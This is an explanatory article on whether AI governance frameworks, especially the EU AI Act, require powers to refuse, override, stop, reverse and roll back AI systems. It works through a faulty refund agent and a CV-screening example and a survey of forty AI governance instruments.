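# Do AI governance frameworks already require the power to refuse, stop and roll back?

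## What does it mean to refuse, stop or roll back an AI process?

AI governance frameworks are the laws, technical standards, guidelines and company policies that set out how organisations should build and use artificial intelligence. They tend to contain broad duties, such as managing an AI system's risks or keeping it under human oversight. Fewer name the specific actions a person might need to take when a system goes wrong: decline to act on its output, halt it, or undo what it has done. These are separate powers, and an organisation can have one without the others, but people often group them together under phrases like "kill switch" or "human in the loop".

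### A refund agent with a fault

A company might use an AI agent to handle refunds. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps by using tools and other software. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law article on halting AI systems, explains that an agent differs from a chatbot because it takes actions instead of only describing them.

Suppose a company's AI agent issues 40 refunds a minute, averaging $50 each. For each refund, it updates the customer's account and emails the customer. The company can cancel a refund within 30 minutes, after which it is final. The company backs up its account records every hour, but nobody can recall an email. One day a fault makes every refund incorrect, and the company starts paying out about $2,000 a minute in error.

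The following terms cover what people at the company might do about this, and what limits them.

| Term | Meaning | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A person decides not to use an AI system, or not to act on its output, before the output takes effect | A clerk holds back a refund that the agent has proposed |
| Override | A person replaces the system's output with a human decision | The clerk changes a proposed $500 to $50 |
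| Stop | Someone interrupts the system while it is running | A manager halts the agent |
| Reversal | Someone cancels a particular output or decision after it has taken effect | The company cancels a refund 20 minutes after issuing it |
| Rollback | Someone returns a system, its data or a process to an earlier recorded state | The company restores its account records from an hourly copy |
| Compensating action | Someone takes a new action to make up for one that nobody can undo | The company sends a letter correcting a mistaken email |
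| Safe state | A condition in which a halted system causes no further harm, including harm from the halt itself | No new refunds go out, and staff can still cancel the recent ones |
| Point of no return | The moment after which people can compensate for an effect but not reverse it | 30 minutes after issue for a refund; the moment of sending for an email |

### Why one power does not bring the others

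Suppose the fault begins at 10:10 and a manager halts the agent at 10:55. By then the agent has issued 1,800 wrong refunds, worth about $90,000. The halt prevents more wrong refunds but doesn't reverse those already issued. Perez notes the same gap in the law, where rules that provide an effective halt don't address what happens afterward. The 600 refunds from the first 15 minutes, about $30,000, are already final. The company can still reverse the other 1,200, but 40 of them become final every minute while people decide what to do.

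It is also possible to have the power to reverse an AI agent's actions without the power to stop it, but this is of little use. A clerk who could cancel an agent's refunds but not halt the agent would have to keep cancelling mistaken refunds as the agent issued more.

It also matters where a stop takes effect. An agent of this kind has a language model that produces a request in text, for instance to pay a customer $50, and an ordinary program that reads the request and makes the payment. Perez uses this split to show that people can stop the agent at the program, by revoking its login, closing its account or cutting its connection, even if the model keeps producing requests. A stop made this way can be partial. If the manager revokes the login for the payment service but forgets the one for email, payments stop but customers keep receiving messages about refunds that never arrive.

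Rollback is a fairly poor remedy in the refund case, though it sounds like the most complete one. The company could restore its clean copy of the account records from 10:00, but this would remove the agent's wrong entries along with every other change made since then, such as a new address that a customer entered at 10:30. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a design guide for cloud software, warns that restoring a system to its original state can overwrite changes made by other programs running at the same time. The restored records would also contain a new error, because they would show no refund for the 600 customers who will keep the money. Restoring them would not remove the emails from 1,800 inboxes.

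The company can now only take compensating action on those 600 refunds. The database researcher Jim Gray, in an interview with the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, described a class of "real actions", like drilling a hole in a piece of metal or firing a missile, that nobody can undo. He also gave the example of handing someone a dollar bill. The giver can only ask for it back, and "that is really another action". The company can likewise write to the 600 customers and ask for its money back, but some will not answer.

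Microsoft also uses "compensating transaction" for a plain cancellation within the permitted time. The narrower sense is more useful for governance because it separates cases where the company reversed its error from cases where it did something else to make up for it, which feel very different to the person affected. Even in the wide sense, compensation may not fully reverse an action. In Microsoft's example of a travel website, cancelling a flight may return only part of the fare under the airline's rules. The compensating steps can also fail, and sometimes a person has to intervene. Microsoft therefore advises designers to mark the points of no return in advance and to place irreversible steps after all the critical checks have succeeded. In the refund case, that would mean checking the refund before sending the email, since the email is the step with no grace period.

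Refusal and override come earlier than any of this. If a clerk had to approve each refund, the fault might have cost nothing. But at 40 refunds a minute, the clerk would have a second and a half for each, enough time to click but too little to judge. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) describes systems like this, where a person is present to tick a box but the designers never built the process to act on that person's judgement. If the company slowed the agent down, or sent only refunds above some amount to a person, that person could judge and refuse the ones they reviewed. The company could also refuse in a broader sense by not letting the agent handle refunds at all.

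Refusal differs from override because it leaves the case undecided. If a clerk refuses a $500 refund, the customer's request still needs an answer, whereas overriding it with a $50 refund decides the request. Neither power includes the authority to stop the agent. A clerk may have full authority over each refund but no authority to switch the agent off, and the manager who can switch it off may never see a refund.

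### When the halt itself does harm

Stopping an AI process is not always safe. Perez compares this to shutting down a chemical plant, where heat, pressure and reactive material remain after the power goes off and can escape if the halt is abrupt. Operators therefore shut the plant down in a set order until it reaches a defined safe state. An AI agent similarly leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions already on their way, and a clean stop has to close each of them.

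In the refund case, if staff can cancel refunds only through the agent, switching it off means they can no longer cancel them, and refunds keep becoming final at 40 a minute. A safe state for this system has to preserve staff's ability to cancel refunds.

What counts as safe, then, depends on the system. The entry *fail-safe* (2015) in Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, includes a note that people should define the safe conditions for the particular application. The notes to *Safe State* in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary, add that some safe states last only while the process is under continuous control, and that a state that is safe in one respect can increase the danger in another. Halting the refund agent protects the company's bank balance, but it also delays refunds that the company owes to customers.

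### Who would hold these powers

An AI system's provider is the organisation that supplies it, and its deployer is the organisation that uses it. If the company bought its refund agent from a software firm, the firm is the provider and the company is the deployer. If the company built the agent itself, it is both. The overseer is the person whose job is to watch the system and intervene. Here that might be a customer service supervisor.

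The difference matters because a power to stop usually needs all of them. As Perez reads the EU AI Act, the provider must build a way to halt a high-risk system, and the deployer must ensure that people oversee it in practice, largely by following the provider's instructions. Because these duties are split, a software firm may ship a working stop function that the company never gives anyone permission to use. Or the company may tell its supervisor to halt the agent in an emergency when the supervisor's screen has no such control. Perez also passes on a warning from the literature on oversight that the person on the front line can be blamed without having had control.

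### What makes something a requirement

Whether an organisation must provide any of these powers depends first on the kind of document that calls for them. A law binds everyone within its reach, and courts or regulators enforce it. A technical standard is an agreed specification, usually published by a standards body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO standards are voluntary. In guidance for the committees that write them, ISO (2019) states that legislation is mandatory and always takes precedence. It bars the committees from including a general instruction to obey the law, partly because including one in only some standards would suggest two grades of legal compliance.

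A voluntary standard can still bind a company, for instance when a customer writes it into a contract. Organisations may follow voluntary guidance, such as the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, as far as they see fit. A company's policy governs its own staff, and the company can rewrite it.

ISO uses "shall" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "must" for constraints from outside the document, such as statutes. A company that cannot halt its agent therefore fails to conform to the sentence "the organisation shall be able to halt the system". If the sentence used "should" instead, the company would only be departing from a recommendation. Even a "shall" in a voluntary standard binds only those who have adopted the standard.

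An auditor tests a company against such sentences. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) defines audit criteria as the requirements against which an auditor compares objective evidence, meaning data that support the existence or truth of something. The requirements can come from a standard, a statute, a contract or the company's own policies. If the evidence shows that the company has not met a requirement, the auditor records a nonconformity.

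An audit criterion is the written requirement that an auditor compares the evidence against. Some criteria are easy to use. If the company's policy reads "the shift supervisor shall be able to halt the refund agent within five minutes", the auditor can ask the supervisor to do it and time how long it takes. If the only criterion is "the company shall manage the risks of its AI systems", it is much less clear what the auditor should ask to see, or whether a missing stop control would count as a failure.

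### The question

Does a general duty to manage risk, or to oversee a system, already contain the powers to refuse, stop and undo?

A framework explicitly requires a power when its text names that power. Such texts are uncommon, at least for stopping. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements on stopping in only seven. Elsewhere, much depends on implied requirements, which are powers that the text does not name but that the organisation needs in order to carry out a duty the text does state. This definition is stricter than the ISO one that auditors may be used to. ISO counts as a requirement any need or expectation that is "stated, generally implied or obligatory", where "generally implied" means that it is custom or common practice to assume the need. A power can be customary without being necessary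 for any stated duty, and some necessary powers may not be customary, particularly with AI agents, where customs have had little time to form.

The refund agent shows why reasonable people could answer differently. A company could hardly claim to manage the risk of an agent that pays out $2,000 a minute if nobody there could halt it. But a duty to manage risk lets the company choose how to do so. It might cap the agent's total payments per hour, buy insurance, or hold every refund for a day before releasing it, and argue that it had managed the risk without a stop control.

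The term "oversight" is no more precise. Manheim and Homewood reviewed how management scholars and AI researchers use it and found it vague and often interchangeable with "control". They propose using "control" for action before or during a system's operation that aims to prevent failures, and "oversight" for retrospective review or policy-level work concerned with detection, remedy and incentives. By that definition, a supervisor who reviews the previous day's refunds every morning is overseeing the agent, even with no power to stop it. They add that oversight meant to prevent failures cannot work without control. Whether a duty of oversight includes the power to stop the agent therefore depends on whether its purpose is to prevent wrong refunds or to find them afterwards, and many frameworks do not make that purpose clear.

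## How can you tell whether a framework already requires these powers?

The most reliable way is to ask the same questions of each clause in the framework, as scholars who study rules already do. The *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (2020), a manual for coding the text of laws and policies, splits a rule into an actor, a word that makes the action compulsory or optional, the action itself, the object that receives it, the conditions, and the penalty for ignoring it. *IG Parser* (2025), which describes software for this coding, gives the example that drivers must stop their vehicle in front of the stop line when the light is red. In this scheme, a rule needs only an actor, an action and conditions, so it can lack a "must", an object or a penalty.

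A rule about halting an AI agent could pass that test and still leave a supervisor unsure what to do. A reader checking whether a framework requires the powers to refuse, stop or undo therefore also needs to ask about speed, proof and restarting.

### Eight questions for a clause

The reader should first check whether the clause binds anyone, which depends on words such as "shall", "should", "may" and "can". In technical standards, "may" gives permission and "can" describes a possibility or a capability (Miesner and Mattiuzzo, 2015, for KAN, a German commission on workplace safety standards). "The supervisor may halt the agent" permits the supervisor to act but doesn't oblige the company to provide a control that works. "The supervisor can halt the agent" only describes an existing control, so the company could remove it without breaching that sentence.

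A binding clause in a statute can be less precise than a company's voluntary manual. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), a study of international rules, treats obligation and precision as separate dimensions. Its third dimension is delegation, which means giving a third party authority to interpret and apply the rule.

The next question is whom the clause binds. Consultants often publish tables that match similar clauses from different frameworks, and Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, argues that these can mislead. The EU AI Act regulates AI systems and the companies that supply or use them, whereas the ISO standard for AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, concerns how an organisation runs itself. If one document obliges a software firm to build a halt control and another obliges its customer to have an oversight policy, a table can list both clauses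 under "human oversight" even if nobody at the customer has access to the control.

The next things to check are which power the clause names and what that power acts on. Halting an agent is different from suspending the service it provides, taking the product off the market or cancelling a payment. A framework's definitions can matter as much as the clause. Perez points out that a "recall" ordered by EU authorities applies to a running AI system only because the AI Act defines the word to include disabling the system's use.

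The trigger is the event that makes the duty apply. Under the *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook*, a rule with no stated condition applies "under all conditions". If a rule states a condition, it matters who decides whether it has been met, and Perez finds that AI instruments often leave this decision to the regulated company. The three remaining questions are how fast the power must work, what proof the organisation must produce, and who may restart the system. Perez finds no instrument that specifies who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence.

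The table below applies the questions to two invented clauses. The first is a typical general duty, and the second is the company's own policy on halting the refund agent.

| Question | "The organisation shall manage identified risks throughout the life of the system" | "The shift supervisor shall be able to halt the refund agent within five minutes" |
|---|---|---|
| Does it bind? | Yes, once the organisation adopts it | Yes, within the company |
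| Whom does it bind? | The organisation as a whole | The company, which must equip a particular role |
| Which power does it name? | None | Stop |
| What does the power act on? | Nothing specific | The refund agent |
| What triggers it? | Someone has identified a risk | No condition, so it applies at any time |
| How fast must it work? | No limit | Five minutes |
| What proof does it demand? | None | None, though a timed test would supply some |
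| Who may restart the system? | No rule | No rule |

Even the second clause doesn't specify when the five minutes begin. If they begin when someone decides to halt the agent, the manager's halt at 10:55 could have met the limit, even though the fault had started 45 minutes earlier.

### Four grades

The answers put each power into one of four grades.

| Grade | What the text contains | Example for stopping the refund agent |
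|---|---|---|
| Explicit and binding | It names the power and makes it compulsory | "The company shall be able to halt the agent" |
| Explicit but advisory | It names the power but only recommends or permits it | "The company should be able to halt the agent" |
| Implied | It doesn't name the power, but nobody could carry out a stated duty without it | "The company shall end a faulty run of payments as soon as it detects one" |
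| Absent | It neither names the power nor contains a duty that needs it | "The company shall keep a record of every refund" |

Each power gets its own grade, because a single law could be explicit about stopping, imply a power to reverse individual decisions and contain nothing on rollback. An implied power is only as binding as the provision it comes from, so a recommendation to manage risks can at most imply a recommendation to be able to stop.

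"Absent" is the hardest grade to justify, because the reader has to search the whole document, including its definitions and annexes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) sensibly includes a field in its coding scheme that separates "nothing found" from "not yet looked", so that a blank entry isn't mistaken for a finding. It also requires coders to copy each provision word for word, in the original language and in English.

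### When a duty implies a power

A duty implies a power only if nobody could meet the duty without it. It isn't enough that the power would help.

English courts make a similar distinction when they decide what a statute implies. In the 2002 case *Regina v Special Commissioner And Another, ex parte Morgan Grenfell and Co*, a tax inspector demanded documents that a company considered confidential legal communications. Lord Hobhouse, one of the judges, wrote that "a necessary implication is not the same as a reasonable implication". The words of the statute must require the implication. It is not enough that Parliament could sensibly have included something, or might well have done so if it had thought about it. The House of Lords had been just as strict in 1991, in *Regina v Richmond Upon Thames London Borough Council*, where a council had charged developers for advice before they applied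 for planning permission. The judges found no implied power to charge, because such a power had to meet a more rigorous test than being "reasonable, conducive, or incidental".

The UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Black) v Secretary of State for Justice* (2017) shows how the test works when the missing provision would clearly do some good. A non-smoking prisoner with health problems complained that his prison was not properly enforcing the statutory ban on smoking in enclosed public places. No provision in the statute expressly applied the ban to the Crown, which in law includes state prisons, and under a long-standing rule a statute binds the Crown only through express words or necessary implication. The judges accepted that excluding Crown premises would deny many people protection. They also stated the test slightly less strictly, so that it is enough if an important purpose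 of the law would fail without the implied provision, even if the law's purpose would not fail completely.

They nevertheless decided, "with considerable reluctance", that the ban did not bind the Crown. Another part of the same Act expressly applied to the Crown, so Parliament evidently knew how to write such a provision when it wanted one. The ban was also "quite workable" without binding the Crown, since the Crown could restrict smoking voluntarily.

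These are English cases about the Crown, legal privilege and council charges. A court elsewhere may read a statute more generously, and an auditor reading a voluntary standard isn't applying English case law. But the cases suggest a workable procedure. The first step is to ask whether an organisation that lacked the power, but did everything else it reasonably could, would still fulfil every important part of the duty. If it would, the duty doesn't imply the power. The second step is to check whether the framework names the same power somewhere else. If it does, its omission here counts against an implication.

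A framework may require one of these powers without requiring the others. For Manheim and Homewood, "oversight" includes correcting wrong decisions afterwards and letting people appeal to a human reviewer. A duty to provide such appeals would imply some power to change a decision. But a company could hear every appeal properly and still have no way to stop the system that produced the decisions.

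### The refund agent under a general duty

Suppose the company has adopted a standard that contains the first clause in the table above, "the organisation shall manage identified risks throughout the life of the system", and has already listed incorrect refunds as a risk. People could still disagree about whether the company must be able to stop its agent.

The argument for a stop duty rests on the phrase "throughout the life of the system", which includes the 45 minutes of the fault. During those minutes the company loses $2,000 a minute to a risk it has already identified, and listing the risk does nothing to reduce the loss. Insurance might repay the company, but the agent would keep emailing customers about refunds that nobody owed them. An hourly cap on payments would help, but only by cutting off the agent's payments at the limit, which is a kind of stop. On this reading, managing the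 risk during the fault requires interrupting something.

The opposite argument begins with the word "manage", which leaves the choice of method to the company. The company could hold every refund and its email for a day before release. The same fault would then produce 1,800 wrong proposals, and staff could refuse them all the next morning, before any were paid, without halting the agent. The word "identified" limits the clause further, because the company would have had no duty to manage this fault if nobody had foreseen the risk. And if another clause of the standard required a shutdown control, say for factory robots, the UK Supreme Court's reasoning about the smoking ban would count against reading an unwritten one into this clause.

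The second argument seems the better account of the clause, because it includes a way to comply without a stop. But that only works for a company that has built the one-day hold, and the company in the example has not. Its refunds go out immediately and become final after 30 minutes, so while the fault continues, only some form of interruption could prevent further losses. The company can therefore satisfy the clause with either a way to halt the agent or a design that makes halting unnecessary. An auditor could record a nonconformity if the company had neither, but not merely because it had no stop control.

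This makes the "implied" grade less stable than the others, because whether a general clause implies a power depends on the system's design. The same clause could imply a power to stop for an agent that pays customers instantly, but not for one that drafts letters for staff to send.

Even on the generous reading, the clause doesn't require that a person be able to stop the agent, since an automatic cap on payments would satisfy it. When the manager halted the agent, the company could still reverse 1,200 refunds worth about $60,000, and managing the risk may well include cancelling them. But the clause doesn't require rollback, because staff could correct the account records one by one. It also doesn't require that a clerk be able to refuse individual refunds, since a good automatic check might catch the errors.

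### What an implied power leaves open

Even if the auditor accepts that the clause implies a stop for this agent, it doesn't specify how quickly the agent must be stopped, who is responsible for stopping it or what counts as proof. Halting the agent at 10:12 would have limited the wrong refunds to about $4,000, compared with $90,000 at 10:55, but the company would have exercised its power to stop either way. Because the clause doesn't assign the job to anyone, a clerk who noticed the fault at 10:15 might have no authority to act, and no manager would have to be reachable. As proof, the company might offer a sentence in a manual or a log of last month's shutdown test. The log is much better evidence, but nothing in the clause requires it.

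Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, describe a similar gap in AI governance more generally. They compared 24 sources, nine of them official frameworks or standards. They found that the frameworks set out obligations, but not the point at which software should block an unsafe action or the evidence that someone should keep. They propose asking four things about any requirement:

- whether someone or something can observe the relevant event before or as it happens;
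- whether the rule is clear enough for software to apply;
- whether an intervention could come early enough to help;
- whether the records would let someone check afterwards.

A rule such as "block any refund larger than the original purchase" does well on the first three, so the company could build it into the program that makes the payments. "Manage identified risks" fails on clarity, because no program could work out from those words which refunds to block. Someone has to turn it into a narrower rule first, and the clause doesn't specify who should do so or how strict that rule should be. Koch and Wellbrock illustrate their questions with one purchasing agent and report no new experiments, so how well the questions work in practice is still unknown.

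### How many frameworks name a stop

Perez's survey of forty instruments in the October 2026 version of *The Law of Stop* gives some idea of how often frameworks explicitly name a stop. He chose documents whose core task is to govern AI systems or services, including national, regional and international instruments, technical standards and AI companies' policies. He doesn't claim to cover every jurisdiction. Some large countries, including the United Kingdom, Canada and India, are missing because they had no binding AI statute as of July 2026.

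Perez checked whether a document lets a public authority order a halt, obliges a private company to carry one out, or requires developers to build the capacity to halt into the system. He also recorded whether the halt would apply to a system in operation, a service or its use, a system's availability on the market, or the decision to develop or deploy a model. In the refund case, these would be the agent, the refund service, the software firm's sale of the agent, and the firm's decision to build or release it.

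Seven of the forty contain a binding stop requirement of any of these kinds. They are the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures (on generative AI and on human-like chatbots), two Korean framework acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Only the requirements in the EU act, the Vietnamese law and the older Korean act (on "intelligent informatization") apply to a system in operation. The other four apply to a service or its use, for example by letting a regulator suspend a service.

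Of the remaining 33 entries in Perez's full table, nine mention halting or holding back a model, but without binding force, and 24 have no stop provision. The nine include ISO/IEC 42001 and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI risk framework. Under the four grades, the seven are roughly "explicit and binding" and the nine "explicit but advisory". The 24 could be "implied" or "absent", and the survey doesn't separate the two. The survey's low count is therefore good evidence that lawmakers seldom write down stop duties, but weaker evidence that organisations have no such duties.

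Korea's newer act, which is specifically about AI, requires companies to respond to safety accidents and to assign people to oversee high-impact AI. Perez thinks both duties presuppose the ability to stop the system, which the act "nowhere requires". He still counts the act among the seven explicit requirements because a minister can order a company to cease a violation, and obeying may mean withdrawing the service. This criterion is fairly generous, since the order concerns the violation and not the AI system. A stricter reader would classify the act as "implied" at most, leaving six explicit requirements.

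The proportion also depends on how you count the documents. Thirteen of the 24 without a stop provision are US state laws on companion chatbots, which Perez lists in a single row of his table. Counting those thirteen as one entry would mean that seven of 28 entries have a binding stop requirement, or 25% instead of 17.5%. Perez reprints the provisions he counted, so readers can check his decisions, though he had to rely on unofficial translations for China and Vietnam.

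His criteria leave out several kinds of law under which someone can stop an AI system. He excluded laws about older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, although a Texas provision requires the state to act when an automated vehicle isn't safe to operate. He also excluded bans on particular outputs, general penalties such as suspending a company's licence, and measures that cut off one user while the system keeps running for everyone else. A government may therefore have more power over AI than its AI laws give it. In June 2026, for example, a US government order based on export controls led Anthropic, an AI company, to withdraw two models from all its users.

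The survey contains little about reversal or rollback because Perez was counting stops. From January 2027, a Colorado law will let people ask for a human to review and reconsider certain decisions that went against them. The company could reverse its decision after such a review, but the survey correctly lists the law as having no stop provision, which doesn't show whether it provides for reversal. The full table mentions rollback only twice, in guidance attached to ISO/IEC 42001 and in Microsoft's internal standard, both of which refer to rollback plans. Someone would have to reread the forty to find out how many require an organisation to be able to undo what its AI system has done.

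## What does the EU AI Act require?

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, explicitly requires most of these powers for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The provider of such a system must enable the deployer's overseers to refuse, override or reverse its output and to halt the system. The Act has no general requirement to be able to roll a system or its data back to an earlier state.

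These rules don't apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's oversight clauses, without changing them, through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI". They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applications, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products, such as medical devices. According to the regulation's introductory notes, the EU delayed them because standards, guidance and national authorities were running late.

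### Which systems the rules cover

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside check under existing EU product law, or because it serves a purpose listed in Annex III. *EU AI Act Article 26 deployer obligations and what enterprises must do*, a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, gives CV screening, credit scoring and decisions about eligibility for benefits as examples from that list.

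Some systems with an Annex III purpose are exempt, such as those that only do preparatory work for an assessment. But the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, according to the copy of the Act in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III*. Profiling means automatically processing someone's personal data to evaluate them, for example to predict how well they would do a job. Software that only puts CVs into a standard layout could therefore be exempt, but software that scores the applicants could not.

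The refund agent from the earlier sections would almost certainly fall outside the high-risk rules, even if the company were in the EU. Annex III doesn't list customer refunds, and the agent isn't part of a regulated product. So the Act wouldn't require anyone to be able to stop it, even if it was issuing wrong refunds. But if a public authority used nearly the same software to decide who gets a welfare benefit, the system would be high-risk.

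The Act would still require some transparency. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* explains that providers must design chatbots and AI agents that deal directly with people so that they know they are dealing with AI. If the refund agent broke this rule, a public authority could act against it under the Act's procedure for risky systems, but only if the agent also endangered health, safety or fundamental rights, according to one of the Act's introductory notes, reproduced by Springlex. The company's loss of money would not meet that condition.

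The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, or to systems developed solely for scientific research, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Most of the Act also doesn't apply directly to some products, including aircraft and, since July 2026, machinery. Instead, the EU plans to put matching requirements into the laws on those products. People overseeing a factory robot would therefore get their powers from machinery law, to which the Commission must add AI requirements that apply by 2 August 2028.

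### The two clauses in Article 14

The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things that a provider must enable overseers to do. Three of them concern understanding the system, such as interpreting its output correctly and staying aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. The other two are powers to act:

- Under Article 14(4)(d), overseers must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output.
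- Under Article 14(4)(e), they must be able to intervene in the system's operation, or to interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

Deciding not to use a system and disregarding its output are both forms of refusal. The clauses therefore name refusal, override, reversal and stop.

Article 14 also specifies the purpose of oversight, which many frameworks leave unclear. Oversight must aim "to prevent or minimise" risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider could hardly meet this aim with a weekly review if the system could do serious harm within minutes.

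The clauses are binding, but providers must enable all five things "as appropriate and proportionate", and Article 14(3) adds that oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A provider might argue that a tool that only produces a list of scores doesn't need a separate stop control, because the recruiter can close the window. That seems fair, since closing the window stops the tool. It would be harder to justify giving overseers no way to stop a system that acts by itself.

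The word "or" is also ambiguous. Point (d) could mean that a provider may pick one of the listed powers, so that a system whose output people can reverse need not let them refuse it first. But the overseer, not the provider, must be able "to decide", which suggests that all the options must be available. Point (e) is less clear because it mentions intervening "or" interrupting, and a provider could claim that letting overseers adjust a running system is enough. That reading is weaker because it makes the words about a safe halt nearly redundant, but the text doesn't rule it out. The amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 14, which could settle both points.

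### A CV-screening system with a fault

Suppose a large employer (the deployer) buys a CV-screening system from a software firm (the provider). About 1,000 people apply for jobs each week. Every night the system scores the day's applications, passes the best to recruiters, 200 a week in total, and emails rejections to the rest. After an update, the system starts treating career breaks as missing experience and wrongly rejects 90 people a week, most of them women. A recruiter notices after two weeks, by which time the system has wrongly rejected 180 people.

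The recruiter's options depend on what the firm and the employer did earlier. The firm can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the employer to carry out, or both. For instance, it might build a pause control and ask the employer to check a sample of rejections every Friday. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions for use to describe these measures, so a firm that left the pause control out of the instructions would be in breach.

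The firm must also assess which oversight measures the system needs and include the assessment in its technical documentation, according to the copy of Annex IV published by DATUREX, a data protection consultancy. If the system had no stop control, the assessment would be the natural place to look for an explanation.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the employer to use the system according to the instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't list the decisions that overseers must be allowed to make, but the duty to give them authority implies permission to use the controls, because they couldn't do their job without it. The employer can divide these powers among its staff as it likes, as long as somebody has each one. For example, it could let recruiters decide on individual applications and give the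 pause control to a manager on call.

If all this is in place, the recruiter can disregard or replace a low score before the nightly emails go out, or reverse a rejection afterwards by inviting the applicant to an interview. Someone with the right authority can pause the system, or decide not to use it for an unusual vacancy.

Article 14 requires a system to wait for a human decision only if it is used for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces. A deployer may not act on such a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though there are exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. No such rule covers CV screening. If the system emailed each rejection as soon as it had scored an application, the recruiter could reverse rejections but couldn't refuse them before they were sent.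 On the stricter reading of point (d), the firm shouldn't sell a system that works this way. EU data protection law also restricts fully automated decisions about people.

### When the employer or the provider must act

The recruiter may choose whether to use these powers, but Article 26(5) requires the employer to suspend use of the system if there is reason to consider that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer must also inform the authorities and either the provider or the distributor. The definition of risk comes from a 2019 EU regulation on product safety checks, under which a risk must exceed what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. Software that screens out women because of their career breaks would probably pose such a risk.

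The duty to suspend use is firmer than the general duties to manage risk discussed earlier, because it doesn't let the employer choose another method. It also implies that the employer must be able to stop using the system. In practice, the employer would need enough staff to read 1,000 applications a week, or would have to delay hiring. An employer that had dismissed most of its recruiters after buying the system could find this difficult, even with a working pause control.

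The duty to suspend use has an odd gap, because it covers only risks from use that follows the instructions. If the employer caused the problem by ignoring the instructions, then read literally, the rule requires the employer to start following them again but not to suspend use.

The European Commission's *Article 20* sets out the software firm's main duty. If the firm has reason to think its system doesn't conform to the Act, it must correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, "as appropriate", and inform its distributors and deployers. If the system also presents a risk, the firm must inform the authorities and investigate the causes, working with the employer if the employer reported the risk.

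These remedies affect the employer very differently. Under the Act's definitions, a withdrawal keeps a system from reaching the market, so it wouldn't affect a copy the employer already uses. A recall can mean returning the system, taking it out of service or disabling it. But because Article 20 lists correction as an alternative, the firm could send out a repaired version without halting anything. That would be sensible if the repair took an hour, but much less so if the system kept rejecting people for a month while the firm fixed it.

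### What public authorities can order

Each EU country has market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale. Under *Article 79* of the Act, an authority that has sufficient reason to think an AI system poses a risk must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority must require the responsible company to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the company doesn't do enough in time, the authority must take provisional measures, such as banning, withdrawing or recalling the system in its own country.

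A CV-screening system could have every control in Article 14 and still discriminate. *Article 82* lets the authority require corrective measures for high-risk systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk. *Article 83* covers formal failings, such as a missing safety mark, a missing registration or unavailable technical documentation. If the provider doesn't fix them, the authority must restrict or prohibit sales of the system, or ensure its recall or withdrawal. A provider could therefore have its system taken off the market because of missing documents, including the assessment of oversight measures.

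Under Regulation 2026/1744, the Commission's AI Office usually takes the national authority's place if the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both an AI system and the general-purpose model behind it. A general-purpose model is one that can do many kinds of task, like the models behind chatbots. The AI Office can order corrective action and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover until the company complies.

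Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may also request that a provider restrict the supply of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it. Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that doesn't comply. If the CV-screening firm had built its system on another company's model, a recall of that model could stop the screening system even if nobody had found fault with the screening. The employer would then need another way to handle its applications.

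### Why reversing an output may not restore the earlier state

The employer can now suspend the system and have the fault corrected, but 180 people have already received wrong rejections. Suppose 60 of them applied for jobs the employer has since filled. For those 60, the point of no return came when someone else signed the contract. The employer can take compensating action by apologising and considering them for other vacancies.

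The recruiter can still reverse the other 120 rejections, but this won't fully restore the earlier state. Some applicants may have accepted other jobs. The system also put forward 200 people every week, so each wrongly rejected applicant left a place for someone whose correct score was lower. Reversing the rejection doesn't settle what should happen to that person, who may already have had an interview.

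It's also unclear what counts as the "output". The Act defines an AI system partly by outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". If the screening system sends the rejections, the rejection is an output. But if the system only produces scores and a separate program sends the emails, then on a literal reading the provider would only have to let the recruiter reverse the score, and the rejection could stay in the other program's records. Two employers could treat their applicants identically but have different powers under Article 14(4)(d) because only one employer's screening system sends the rejections itself.

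Before reversing anything, the employer must find the 180 people affected. The system's automatic logs can help, and Article 26 requires deployers to keep any of these logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If the software firm holds the logs, the employer may need the firm's help.

The employer might prefer to roll back. Reinstalling the version from before the update could end the wrong rejections quickly, but it would leave the earlier ones in place. Restoring the applicant database from two weeks ago would remove those rejections from the records, along with every application received since. The Act doesn't name either kind of rollback among the things overseers must be able to do. Article 20 doesn't imply it either, because the firm could repair the current version or disable the system instead. Article 15 mentions backup plans, but only as a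 way providers may make a system robust. Under the four grades used earlier, rollback is therefore absent from the oversight rules.

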